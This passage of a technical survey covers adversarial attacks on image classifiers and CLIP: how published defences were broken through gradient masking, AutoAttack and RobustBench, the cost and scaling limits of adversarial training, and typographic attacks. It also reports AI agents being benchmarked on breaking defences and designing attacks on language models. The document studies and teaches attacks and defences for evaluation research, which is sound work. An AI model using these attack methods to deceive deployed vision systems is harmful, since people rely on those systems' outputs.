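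Thermometer encoding, one of the six broken defences, works much like the rounding in this example. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Raising the value to 0.69 leaves the row unchanged and raising it to 0.71 flips the seventh digit, so the encoding's slope is zero almost everywhere. The inventors reported 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, or 80% in combination with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues used a smooth substitute for the encoding and reduced these figures to 0% and 30%. The 30% is lower than adversarial training achieves alone, because the attack used to generate the training images was too weak to find the most damaging perturbations.

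The original results already gave reason to doubt the white-box evaluation. The white-box attack left the combined defence's accuracy at 80%, while images perturbed on a different network lowered it to 67%, even though an attacker who knows less about the network should not do better.

Randomness can mask gradients too. One defence resized each ImageNet photograph at random and padded it to a fixed size, so a gradient computed for one random choice was partly wrong for the next. Its inventors reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and said an attack over more random choices was computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random choices and reduced accuracy to zero.

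Very long computations cause a related problem, because gradients passed back through them tend to shrink to nothing or grow without limit. PixelDefend used an image-generating model to replace each picture with a similar but more probable one before classifying it. Athalye and colleagues reduced its reported accuracy from 46% to 9% by approximating the gradient of the cleaning step. Defense-GAN uses nearly the same idea, but their attack on it succeeded on only 45% of the MNIST digit images they tested.

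Adversarial training adds no step between the pixels and the network. PGD finds perturbations that fool the MIT network about as often as Mądry and colleagues had reported, as expected of a defence with usable gradients. The training's protection is modest, but it comes from the network's weights and does not depend on the attack malfunctioning.

### Thirteen more defences in 2020

By 2020, almost every new defence came with some kind of adaptive test, up from a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether these tests were good enough. They chose thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) and circumvented all of them. Their attacks used only known techniques and were consistently simpler than those in the original papers.

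The table gives six of their results on CIFAR-10. The budget is 8/255, except for the diverse ensemble, where it is about 2.5/255.

| Defence | Reported robust accuracy | Re-measured | What the original test lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all layers, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | Direct attacks that work without exact gradients |
| Error-correcting codes across many networks | 57% | under 5% | A fix for unstable arithmetic that spoiled the gradient |
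| Ensemble of deliberately diverse networks | 48.4% | 0% | Enough attack steps |
| Mixup inference (blending the image with others) | about 57% | 43.9% | Gradients computed through the blending |
| ME-Net (dropping and rebuilding pixels), with adversarial training | about 50% | 32% | Averaging over the random choices |
| Adversarially trained detectors added to a classifier | 30% | 11% | A loss that matched the attacker's goal |

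The diverse ensemble's accuracy under attack depended heavily on the attack's settings. Its inventors ran PGD for ten steps. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%, and raising the number of steps to 250 lowered it to 10%. Running the attack three times on each image left 7%. A different kind of attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and works back towards the original, eventually lowered accuracy to zero.

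The k-winners-take-all defence masks gradients on purpose. Each layer keeps only its largest values and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can alter which values survive and make the output jump. The gradient at any one point is therefore a poor guide to the output even a short distance away. Tramèr and colleagues recovered the overall slope by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image.

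Detectors failed for a different reason. One flagged images whose classification changed too much when it added noise. It caught standard attacks because these tend to leave an image either very close to a decision boundary or classified with abnormally high confidence, but an attack can fool a network without doing either. Tramèr and colleagues made the class scores of a perturbed image resemble those of an ordinary picture from another class, which cut the detection rate from a reported 71.4% to between 10% and 17%. A further refinement reduced it to zero.

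Some of the defences did worse than the methods they were meant to improve. ME-Net scored 32%, while adversarial training alone scored more than 40% on the same type of network. Mixup inference added almost nothing to its base network, which scored 42.5% on its own. The inventors of all but one of the defences accepted that the attacks worked, and the inventors of the other did not reply.

### AutoAttack and the RobustBench leaderboard

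Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", but experts cannot study every new defence by hand. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) partly addresses this problem with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the user to choose.

Two of the four attacks are versions of APGD, which is PGD with an automatic step size. APGD starts with steps of twice the perturbation limit and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image so far. The large early steps explore the allowed region before smaller ones refine the result.

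The first version of APGD raises the usual training loss, cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. When that probability is almost 1, the computer may round the gradient to zero. A network can reach this state merely by multiplying all its class scores by a large constant, which changes none of its answers. The second version therefore uses a ratio. In its simplest form, for an image that the network classifies correctly, the loss is

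−(highest score − second-highest score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

Multiplying every score by ten leaves this ratio unchanged. AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at each of nine wrong classes in turn.

The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that help, using no gradients and up to 5,000 queries per image. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

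Results for three CIFAR-10 defences at about 8/255 show why AutoAttack needs this variety. The figures are the percentages of images still classified correctly.

| Defence | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, ratio loss | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT adversarial training | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| A new training loss | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |
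| k-winners-take-all | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |

The three gradient-based attacks give very similar results on the adversarially trained network, but at least one attack fails badly on each of the other two networks. Cross-entropy APGD alone would have made the new training loss look like the strongest defence by far, and FAB did not fool the k-winners-take-all network on a single image.

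Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 networks that always give the same answer for the same image. It found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one network, where its figure was 0.03 points higher. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. The most robust networks all used some form of adversarial training, but using it did not guarantee that the reported accuracy was correct. The robust accuracy of TRADES, the method with the adjustable trade-off, fell only from 56.4% to 53.1%, but that of a method that perturbs training images by spreading their features apart fell from 60.6% to 36.6%.

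AutoAttack became a common way to test defences because it needs no tuning, takes about as much computation as an ordinary evaluation and finds many errors that authors miss. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the field's main leaderboard. Croce and Hein, who developed it, recommend it only as a minimum test for new defences.

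*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) built its leaderboard around AutoAttack and set three entry rules to exclude defences that AutoAttack cannot test reliably. A network must in general have non-zero gradients with respect to the image. It must give the same answer each time for a given image, which excludes defences that add random noise, including some with provable guarantees. It must not run an optimisation procedure while classifying, because computing gradients through such a loop is difficult or takes a lot of computing power. Croce and colleagues accept that these rules may bias the leaderboard and plan to relax them if reliable standard tests appear.

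The organisers fix the perturbation budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and rerun AutoAttack themselves. A warning appears when AutoAttack's result may be unreliable. Anyone can submit a stronger attack, and the leaderboard then shows the lower figure in a separate column for the best known robust accuracy. k-winners-take-all is still listed, with 7.4% in that column, down from 18.5% under AutoAttack.

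### The same failure in newer defences

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) modifies an adversarially trained network without further training. It adds an operator before each activation function, the step that makes each layer's response nonlinear. If an internal value lies within a set distance of its average over the training images, the operator replaces it with that average. Values farther from the average pass through unchanged. The idea is that small variations around the average carry little information about the image, but an attacker can exploit them.

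The operator is another staircase function with a flat section, this time inside the network. Amini and colleagues note that its gradient is zero near the average and give this as a reason to add it only after training. Yet they measured its benefit with standard APGD and AutoAttack, whose gradient-based attacks get no gradient through the flat sections. They reported 72.08% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, compared with 71.07% for the original network.

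On RobustBench, as it stood in April 2026, APGD with a BPDA approximation lowers that result to 68.94%. A later version, built on the leaderboard's best network, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would be a record. When attacked with the approximation, it scores 73.10%, slightly below the unmodified network's 73.71%. Both versions therefore score lower than the networks they were meant to improve, and the later one's small deficit of 0.61 points does not support the original claim of a gain.

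An entry that adds a neural differential equation, a layer that computes its output by following a continuous process, failed in a similar way. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 71.28%, but perturbations computed on the base network lower this to 64.20%, below the base network's own 66.56%.

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) aimed for robustness without adversarial training. It combines predictions from several layers of a network, which receives the image at several resolutions with added noise. This is meant to prevent a perturbation from misleading all the layers and resolutions at once. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found that the noise and the way of combining predictions severely masked the gradient. With standard adaptive techniques, they lowered robust accuracy at 8/255 from 62% to 11% on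 CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

An earlier version of that re-evaluation had a bug that made the perturbations ten times larger than the defence allowed. The corrected version also includes results from a second group that tested the defence independently. With the bug fixed, the defended network keeps a little accuracy, more than an undefended network would at this perturbation budget but far less than adversarial training provides.

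Gradient masking can occur without rounding or randomness. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports strong masking in fully differentiable networks after a small network was added in front of the classifier. A rule against zero gradients cannot catch every such case.

### AI agents as testers

Adapting an attack takes expert time, so researchers have begun to measure whether AI agents can do it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) collects 51 implementations of published image defences and 24 simplified ones from a course for students. An agent receives the code of each defence and 1,000 images to perturb, and succeeds if it reduces accuracy to less than half its value on the unperturbed images.

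Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the published code, breaking 11 of the 51 defences, and it broke 13 of the 24 exercises. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the exercises but only 6 or 9 of the real defences (the paper gives both figures). General-purpose coding agents, which lacked Carlini and colleagues' step-by-step procedure, broke none.

In this procedure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 defences to run in a usable form and obtained gradients for 22. A one-step attack worked on 13 and a multi-step attack on 11. When a defence masked its gradients so that they pointed in unhelpful directions, the agent never found the right fix. Old software was another obstacle, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library.

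These results are for models from early 2025, which had trouble with old code as well as with the attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), agents designed white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. That result weakens the 2020 view that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, but it does not measure how well agents break image defences.

### What a robustness test can establish

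A sound evaluation starts with a testable claim that specifies the dataset, the norm, the perturbation budget and what the attacker knows. Athalye and colleagues accept that a defender may keep some things secret, such as the weights, but say the attacker should at least know the network's design and training method and be able to query it. They also reject artificial limits on the attacker's computing power, because a network is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one.

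The attack must cover the complete defence, including any cleaning step, and average over any random choices. Its loss must also match its goal. For example, one attack on the adversarially trained detectors in the 2020 study wasted much of its budget by raising the scores of all the wrong classes, when it only needed to fool the detector for one of them. The attack should run until more steps and restarts make no difference. Adding several near-copies of PGD helps little, because they tend to fail in the same cases.

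Some results point to a faulty test even before anyone finds a better attack:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than a multi-step one.
- An attack without gradients does better than one that uses them.
- Random guessing finds perturbations that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger budget does not lead to more successes.
- An unlimited budget leaves some accuracy, although the attacker could replace the whole image.

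In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of networks that read voting ballots, one network kept 16% accuracy under a multi-step attack with a budget of 255/255, which allows any change to any pixel. The researchers recognised this as gradient masking and developed a better loss for APGD. The error-correcting defence in the 2020 study showed a similar sign, keeping nearly 40% accuracy when every pixel could change by half of full brightness. But its inventors took the fall in accuracy as the budget grew as evidence of real robustness.

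A defence can pass all these checks and still fail against an attack nobody has tried, so accuracy measured under any one attack is only an upper limit on accuracy under the strongest possible attack. This is also true of adversarial training, but years of stronger attacks have lowered the MIT network's accuracy by only a few points. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still counts adversarial training as robust in practice, but notes that it scales poorly to large models and does not carry over to other types of attack.

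Certified methods give a lower limit on robust accuracy by proving that no perturbation within the budget can change the answer for a given share of images. Croce and colleagues point out that finding the exact share is computationally intractable in general, and that the proven figure is often far below the true one. The proven figure can come close to the upper limit found by attacks when a network is trained to be certifiable. One such CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255 and scores 32.64% under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two. But it classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly.

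## The CIFAR-10 scaling study: what robustness costs and where it levels off

Adversarial training has held up better than the alternatives. On CIFAR-10, the MIT network of 2017 keeps 44% accuracy under attack at 8/255, and the best networks now keep about 75%. Much of the gain came from larger networks and millions of extra training images. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory trained more than 200 networks to predict how much more the same method could improve. They concluded that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take an impractical amount of computing.

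### What one update costs

An ordinary training update takes one forward and one backward pass. A PGD attack with K steps adds K more of each before the weights change. If every backward pass took the same amount of compute, an update would need about K + 1 times as much compute as usual. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives this rule. Seven steps would take about 8 times as much compute, and ten steps about 11 times.

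Bartoldson and colleagues put the work for their ten-step recipe at 9 times that of ordinary training. The figures differ because PGD steps skip part of the backward pass. A full backward pass carries the gradient back through the layers and works out how each weight should change, and each of these takes about as much work as a forward pass. Ordinary training needs both, so an update takes the work of three forward passes. The attack needs only the gradient for the image, so each PGD step takes the work of two. The TRADES loss, which compares the network's outputs on clean and attacked images, adds some more work.

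| Part of one TRADES update | Cost, in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Clean answer that the attack tries to change | 1 |
| Ten PGD steps | 20 |
| Forward passes on the clean and attacked images | 2 |
| Backward pass through both | 4 |
| Total | 27 |

The total of 27 units is 9 times the 3 units of ordinary training. Plain PGD training with ten steps would take 23 units, or 7.7 times the compute of ordinary training. Running times fall between this unit count and the K + 1 rule. Shafahi and colleagues list 780 minutes for ordinary training of a CIFAR-10 network and 5,418 for seven-step PGD training, a factor of 6.9. For seven steps, the K + 1 rule gives a factor of 8 and the unit count gives 5.7.

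### Free and fast training

Shafahi and colleagues removed nearly all of this overhead with a method they call "free" adversarial training. The backward pass that updates the weights can also compute the gradient for the image with almost no extra work. That yields only one attack step per update, so they train on the same batch m times in a row, changing the weights and the perturbation together each time. To keep the total work constant, they divide the number of epochs by m. With m = 8, training took 785 minutes, and the network kept 46.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 45.8% for seven-step training. However, raising m from 2 to 10 lowered clean accuracy from 91.5% to 83.9%.

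*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) changed the starting point of the one-step attack that had failed in earlier work. The new attack starts at a random point within the limit of 8/255, takes one step of 10/255, and clips the result to that limit. An epoch (one pass through the training images) takes about as much computation as two ordinary ones. Training with this attack reached 45% robust accuracy in 6 minutes on a single consumer graphics card, while the MIT group's code needed 4,966 minutes to reach the same level.

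Most of that saving came from Wong and colleagues' use of a smaller network, lower-precision arithmetic and a learning-rate schedule that needs far fewer epochs. With these changes, seven-step PGD training took 17.5 minutes to reach 45%, so the one-step attack accounts for less than a threefold reduction in training time. Seven-step training reached 50.7% in 69 minutes, while the best one-step network reached 46.1%.

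Fast training can also collapse. When the attack started from the clean image or took a step of 16/255, accuracy under PGD dropped to zero while clean accuracy stayed at 85% or more. Wong and colleagues call this catastrophic overfitting. Because it sets in suddenly, they could preserve some robustness by checking a small batch with PGD and stopping as soon as accuracy fell. The networks stopped early had 39% to 40% accuracy under attack but only 71% on clean images.

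Wong and colleagues suggested that the random start helps because the attacked images then cover the whole budget and not just its corners. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues instead that this variety matters little, and that the random start works because it shortens the average perturbation, which keeps the attack in the region where the loss is close to linear. If so, the random start should fail at larger budgets, and it does at 16/255, where fast training reached 22.2% robust accuracy, compared with 30.7% for ten-step PGD training. The collapse is still enough of an open problem that *SORA*, a 2026 paper on fast training, includes plain one-step training as a baseline for measuring how well other methods avoid it.

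RobustBench lists the fast network's accuracy under AutoAttack as 43.2% and the free network's as 41.5%, just below the MIT network's 44.0%. The shortcuts roughly matched the 2017 result with less computation, but researchers who wanted more robustness kept training against ten-step attacks.

### A formula for robust loss

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a network's performance from its size and the amount of training data. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted theirs to eight WideResNets, the wide residual networks common in this field, with 6 million to 316 million parameters (adjustable weights).

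CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, far too few for adversarially trained networks, which overfit badly. The researchers therefore used image generators to make seven sets of synthetic images, the largest of which contained 100 million images each. They measured quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower FID is better, and zero is a perfect match. The sets' scores ranged from 35.5 down to 1.65. Apart from rare repeats, each network trained on each image only once, so the runs show how much a new image helps.

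With N for the number of parameters, D for the number of training images and F for the FID, the fitted formula is

loss = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 · (1 + F)^−0.28 / D^0.23 + 0.48 · (1 + F)^0.16

The loss is the TRADES loss on attacked test images. A larger network shrinks the first term, and more data shrinks the second. Neither affects the third, which is the floor. Poor training images raise the floor from 0.48 with perfect data to 0.56 at an FID of 1.65. They also shrink the second term, so extra data can remove less of the loss.

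To turn loss into accuracy, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · loss

The study's best network is a good test of the fit because it is larger than any network used to make it. It has 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, drawn from 300 million different synthetic images with some original photographs mixed in. At an FID of 1.65, the three terms are 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561, which add up to 0.695. The line converts that sum to a predicted 74%. The network scored 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images. The agreement is slightly looser than these figures suggest, because the line was meant for a 40-step PGD test, on which scores run about a point higher than under AutoAttack.

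Training takes about 7,822 · N · D operations, or 1.4 × 10²¹ for this network, compared with the usual estimate of 6 · N · D for language models. The attack accounts for a factor of nine in this difference, and most of the rest arises because a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in the image.

Since the exponents on N and D are almost equal, the most compute-efficient way to lower the loss is to enlarge the network and the dataset at about the same rate. The previous record-holder, which had 267 million parameters, had not done this and reached 70.7%, while a network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same total compute, reached 71.6%. According to the formula, a network half the ideal size needs only about 10% more training compute to match the ideal one, and it then takes less compute to run.

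### Why more computing helps so little

Because the exponents are small, further progress takes much more computation. If network and data grow together, ten times the computation removes only about 24% of the loss above the floor. Starting from the best network, with images of the same quality, the formula gives an accuracy gain of about 2.4 points for the first tenfold increase in computation and 1.8 for the next. With unlimited computation, accuracy would level off at about 84%, because synthetic images with an FID of 1.65 set the floor at 0.56. Perfect synthetic images would lower the floor to 0.48 and raise the limit to about 90%.

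Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human level, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations even with perfect images. That is around 700 million times what their best network used, and would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024, or 75 years on a million of them. The published coefficients give about 89% at that point, so "human level" is approximate.

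At about the same time, Debenedetti and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with simpler methods. They trained 320 WideResNets on CIFAR-10, varying the size, the loss, the number of attack steps and whether the training set included a million synthetic images. The best robust accuracy at each level of computation grew as computation to the power 0.01, so ten times the computation would raise it from 60% to about 61.4%. Electricity use grew almost in proportion to computation. Returns were better with synthetic images, which fits Bartoldson and colleagues' emphasis on data.

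Bhavya Kailkhura worked on both papers, so this is not fully independent confirmation. Debenedetti and colleagues also failed to reproduce a published result. The original paper reported 63.58%, but their version, built from its description and code, reached 59.92%. That 3.7-point gap is larger than the gain either formula predicts from ten times more computing, so small details of a training recipe can matter more than scale.

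### Attacked images that people also get wrong

A ceiling below 100% could come from a flaw in the formula or from attacked images that have no right answer. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and the AI model GPT-4 sorted the attacked versions into the ten classes and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then did the same with the clean versions.

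The people classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly on average, about 25% lower than their score on the clean ones. GPT-4 classified 44% correctly. If people would also have been right about all 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their average over the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%. The finding that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their label comes from this estimate.

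A stricter count gives a lower figure of 727 invalid images, or 7.3% of the test set. The researchers called an image valid if at least two of the four raters chose its label, or if one did so with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had produced a picture of something else, such as a horse that now looked like a dog, and most raters made the same mistake as the network. Some of the other invalid images had no recognisable object.

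The study is small, and its raters were the researchers themselves. Some of the errors may also have nothing to do with the attack. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, and the network misclassified 632 of the 10,000 clean images, so nearly a quarter of the 2,629 were hard before the attack. Other parts of the design make people look better than they are. The raters were assumed to get the other 7,371 images right, but nobody checked, and the attack was designed to fool a network rather than people. An attacker who could compute gradients through a human visual system would presumably cause more errors.

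Even so, a score of 73.71% is closer to the best possible result than it appears. Without the 727 invalid images, the network scores 79.5% and people score 96.5%. Deleting those images would not fix the benchmark permanently, because an attack on a different network would make different images invalid. Bartoldson and colleagues argue for a new kind of attack that keeps the original label valid. They also found that the weaker attack used in training can make an image of a horse look like something between a horse and a dog, which suggests that adversarial training sometimes teaches a network the wrong answer.

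The result also shows that these perturbations are not always imperceptible. An attack at 8/255 usually adds only faint noise when it targets an ordinary network, but it can change what the picture shows when it targets a robust one.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, had found this effect with larger pictures and many more people. They perturbed photographs using either an ordinary ResNet-50 or adversarially trained versions of it. Online participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine animal categories. At an ℓ2 size of 30, perturbations computed on a robust network changed about 90% of people's answers, while those computed on the ordinary network had almost no effect. When the researchers targeted a particular wrong animal, people chose it 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. Blending in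 a real photograph of the target animal, within the same ℓ2 limit, had no effect.

Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 image, a perturbation with an ℓ2 size of 30 changes each color value by about 20 brightness levels. It is ten times the budget on which the network trained. Surprisingly, random changes of this size don't alter which animal people see. Viewing times from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds gave much the same results, so the short glimpse doesn't explain why people were misled. Perturbations still had to be about twice as strong for people as for a robust network to mislead both equally often.

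A likely explanation is that adversarial training removes the fragile cues that only networks use, so an attack has to alter shapes and textures that people rely on too. Bartoldson and colleagues point out that a more robust network is therefore also a better tool for making pictures that deceive people.

### From 44% to 75%

RobustBench lists the successive improvements in robust accuracy at 8/255. The last row of the table is a newer result that was not on the leaderboard in April 2026.

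| Year | Network | Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | MIT network | none | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | unlabelled photographs | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | photographs | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.7% | 73.7% |
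| 2025 | ViT-L/2 | 50 million synthetic | 95.8% | 75.0% |

The 2024 network was still first on the April 2026 list, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), from June, also ranks it first. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, instead names MeanSparse as the most robust by AutoAttack score, although MeanSparse scores just below the 2024 network under an adapted attack. All 98 defended networks that Bunzel counts on this leaderboard date from 2024 or earlier, so the list no longer closely reflects the field.

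The 2025 result comes from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025), which replaced the WideResNet with a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into small patches and learns how they relate to one another. The transformer reached 74.97% with fewer parameters than the 2024 network and a sixth as many different synthetic images, which were of slightly lower quality. It needed 10,000 epochs of training to do so, and had reached 72.2% after 2,000.

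Robust networks are also still less accurate on clean images than ordinary ones. Bunzel found that the 98 robust networks averaged 12.0 points below the best ordinary classifier, which scores 99.5%, and 7.6 points below ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The gap is smaller for the leading robust networks, and the vision transformer is within four points of the best ordinary classifier.

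### How far to trust the ceiling

The lowest loss in the data used to fit the 2024 formula is about 0.7, and the formula's floor is 0.48. Nobody has observed a network near that floor, so the 90% figure depends entirely on the shape of the curve. Bartoldson and colleagues also tried a plain power law with no floor and a more flexible formula in which poor images cause overfitting sooner. They describe the results as similar, which is true for choosing the size of the next network.

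The three formulas' predictions diverge when extrapolated further. For 10²⁵ operations and images with an FID of 1.76, the plain power law predicts a loss of 0.50, the main formula 0.61 and the flexible one 0.63. The accuracy line converts these losses to accuracies of 88%, 80% and 79%. With perfect images, the flexible formula levels off at about 87% rather than 90%. The accuracy line is another weak point because it would give 126% accuracy at a loss of zero, so it cannot hold everywhere. A slight bend below a loss of 0.7 would move the ceiling by several percentage points.

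The ceiling and the human score of 90.5% are both rough numbers, so their match is only weak evidence that invalid images cause the ceiling. Scaling laws for language models also include a floor, so finding one here doesn't show that invalid images cause it. The invalid images come from attacks on one network, and attacks on a better network might well produce more of them.

The formula also assumes a WideResNet trained with ten-step TRADES on images it sees once. Wu and colleagues instead used a transformer and repeated their images about ten times. Their model did about two points better than the roughly 73% the formula predicts for a WideResNet of the same size, even if every repeat counts as a new image. This shifts the curve but doesn't show that its slope is different. No one has run the same fit for transformers, and the estimate of 10³⁰ operations is so high because of the exponents.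 A new architecture that changed the exponents would overturn the estimate, but a tenfold saving would still leave the required compute out of reach.

The benefit of a larger network also depends on the kind of perturbation. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that each tenfold increase in parameters lowered the success rate of its attacks by about 13 points. But those attacks used masks, random perturbations and image corruptions rather than patterns computed from the network's gradients, so they provide little evidence about the ceiling at 8/255.

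The formula does not include compute used at inference. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) finds that using more inference compute, for instance on a longer prompt, can make a model more robust to strong multimodal attacks, provided its training already enables it to follow security instructions. A CIFAR-10 classifier takes no instructions, so this method is available only to larger systems such as vision-language models.

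## Written words and invisible pixel changes compared as attacks on the same encoder

Unlike CIFAR-10 classifiers, CLIP can read text in images, an ability it learned from the captions in its training data. An attacker can exploit this by writing a wrong answer on an object. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) put a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. They called this use of readable words to mislead a model a typographic attack. Pixel changes too small to see can produce the same wrong answer, but the two attacks call for different defences.

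### Two ways to turn an apple into an iPod

The label works because some individual neurons in CLIP respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. One neuron responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", so writing dollar signs over a picture of a dog can make CLIP classify the picture as a piggy bank. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a summary of the same research, notes that the attack needs only pen and paper.

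Goh and colleagues measured how often such attacks succeed by digitally adding words to 1,000 ImageNet photographs, always in the same eight places, which changed 7% to 8% of the pixels. The word "trash" made CLIP choose "waste container" 95.4% of the time, "shark" led to "great white shark" 62.2% of the time, and "meow" led to "Siamese cat" 46.5% of the time. On one photograph of a chihuahua, the word "pizza" lowered the probability of the correct breed from 17.5% to 1.5% and made "pizza" the top answer at 83.7%. The researchers found these words by checking what individual neurons respond to and by trying short class names until some worked.

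An attacker can make CLIP answer "iPod" without putting a written label on the apple. They use PGD to change the photograph's pixels so that its embedding moves towards CLIP's embedding of the sentence "A photo of an iPod." If each pixel value changes by no more than a small limit, such as 4/255, a person still sees an apple.

Stanislav Fort (2021), in *Pixels still beat text*, tried both attacks on the same CLIP model, using CIFAR-10 pictures and digital copies of handwritten stickers. Adding a sticker with a class name typically changed CLIP's answer to that class. Fort then perturbed the whole picture, including the sticker, towards a third class, and the answer changed again. In one example, CLIP classified a bird with a "deer" sticker as an automobile with 98% confidence. The confidence was still 96% when Fort perturbed only the pixels outside the sticker, but perturbing only the sticker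 often failed. In an earlier post, *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime*, Fort typically needed fewer than 100 gradient steps to give a wrong class a probability above 90%.

Stickers with the correct class name raised CLIP's accuracy from 87.37% to 100%, but the pictures were still easy to attack by changing their pixels. The title of Fort's post overstates this result a little, because adding a new sticker to the perturbed picture changed the answer back. The most recent attack tended to determine CLIP's answer. The pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and Fort gives examples rather than success rates.

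### Finding the words or ignoring them

Anyone who looks at the apple can see the label. A text-recognition program can also extract the word, and the system can check it against a list, warn the user or paint over it. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026) show in *SCAM* how much painting over the words can help. They took 1,162 photographs of objects, each next to a note with an unrelated handwritten word, then covered the writing with the colour of the note. LLaVA's image encoder had to choose between the object's name and the written word. It chose correctly for 99.22% of the covered images but only 33.85% of the uncovered ones, well below the 50% that guessing would give.

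The researchers knew where the words were, but an automatic screen has to find them. Painting over all text would also erase the text on road signs, price tags and documents that users want the model to read.

Other defences leave the image unchanged and make the encoder or classifier less sensitive to text in it. Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, trained an extra vector placed before the class name in CLIP's text input. It raised accuracy on photographs of objects with real written labels from 46.82% to 64.52%, and lowered average accuracy on ordinary datasets from 61.55% to 60.91%.

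In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) instead looked for the parts of the encoder that process written words. CLIP's vision transformer collects information from the image's patches in a summary vector, the class token, and components called attention heads control how much comes from each patch. Hufe and colleagues found that information about written words reaches the class token mainly in the second half of the network, through a few heads that focus on patches with text. They ranked the heads by this focus and switched them off one by one, keeping a change only if it helped against typographic attacks. They stopped before accuracy on clean images had fallen by one percentage point.

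This meant switching off at most 10.1% of the heads, with no further training. On one large CLIP model, accuracy on RTA-100, a set of 1,000 photographs of labelled objects, rose from 54.4% to 71.0%. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) instead suppressed individual text-related features, with results close to those of Defense-Prefix. Combining the two raised accuracy on one set of photographs to 88%, compared with 83% for Defense-Prefix alone and 54% with no defence.

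Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) report most of the best recent results in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*. They split each head's output into separate features and looked for heads whose features respond to images that have little in common except text. They stopped those heads from passing information from the patches to the class token. A second version does this only when a head is unusually active, so it interferes less with images that contain no text. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five CLIP models.

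| Defence | ImageNet-100, no attack | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 |
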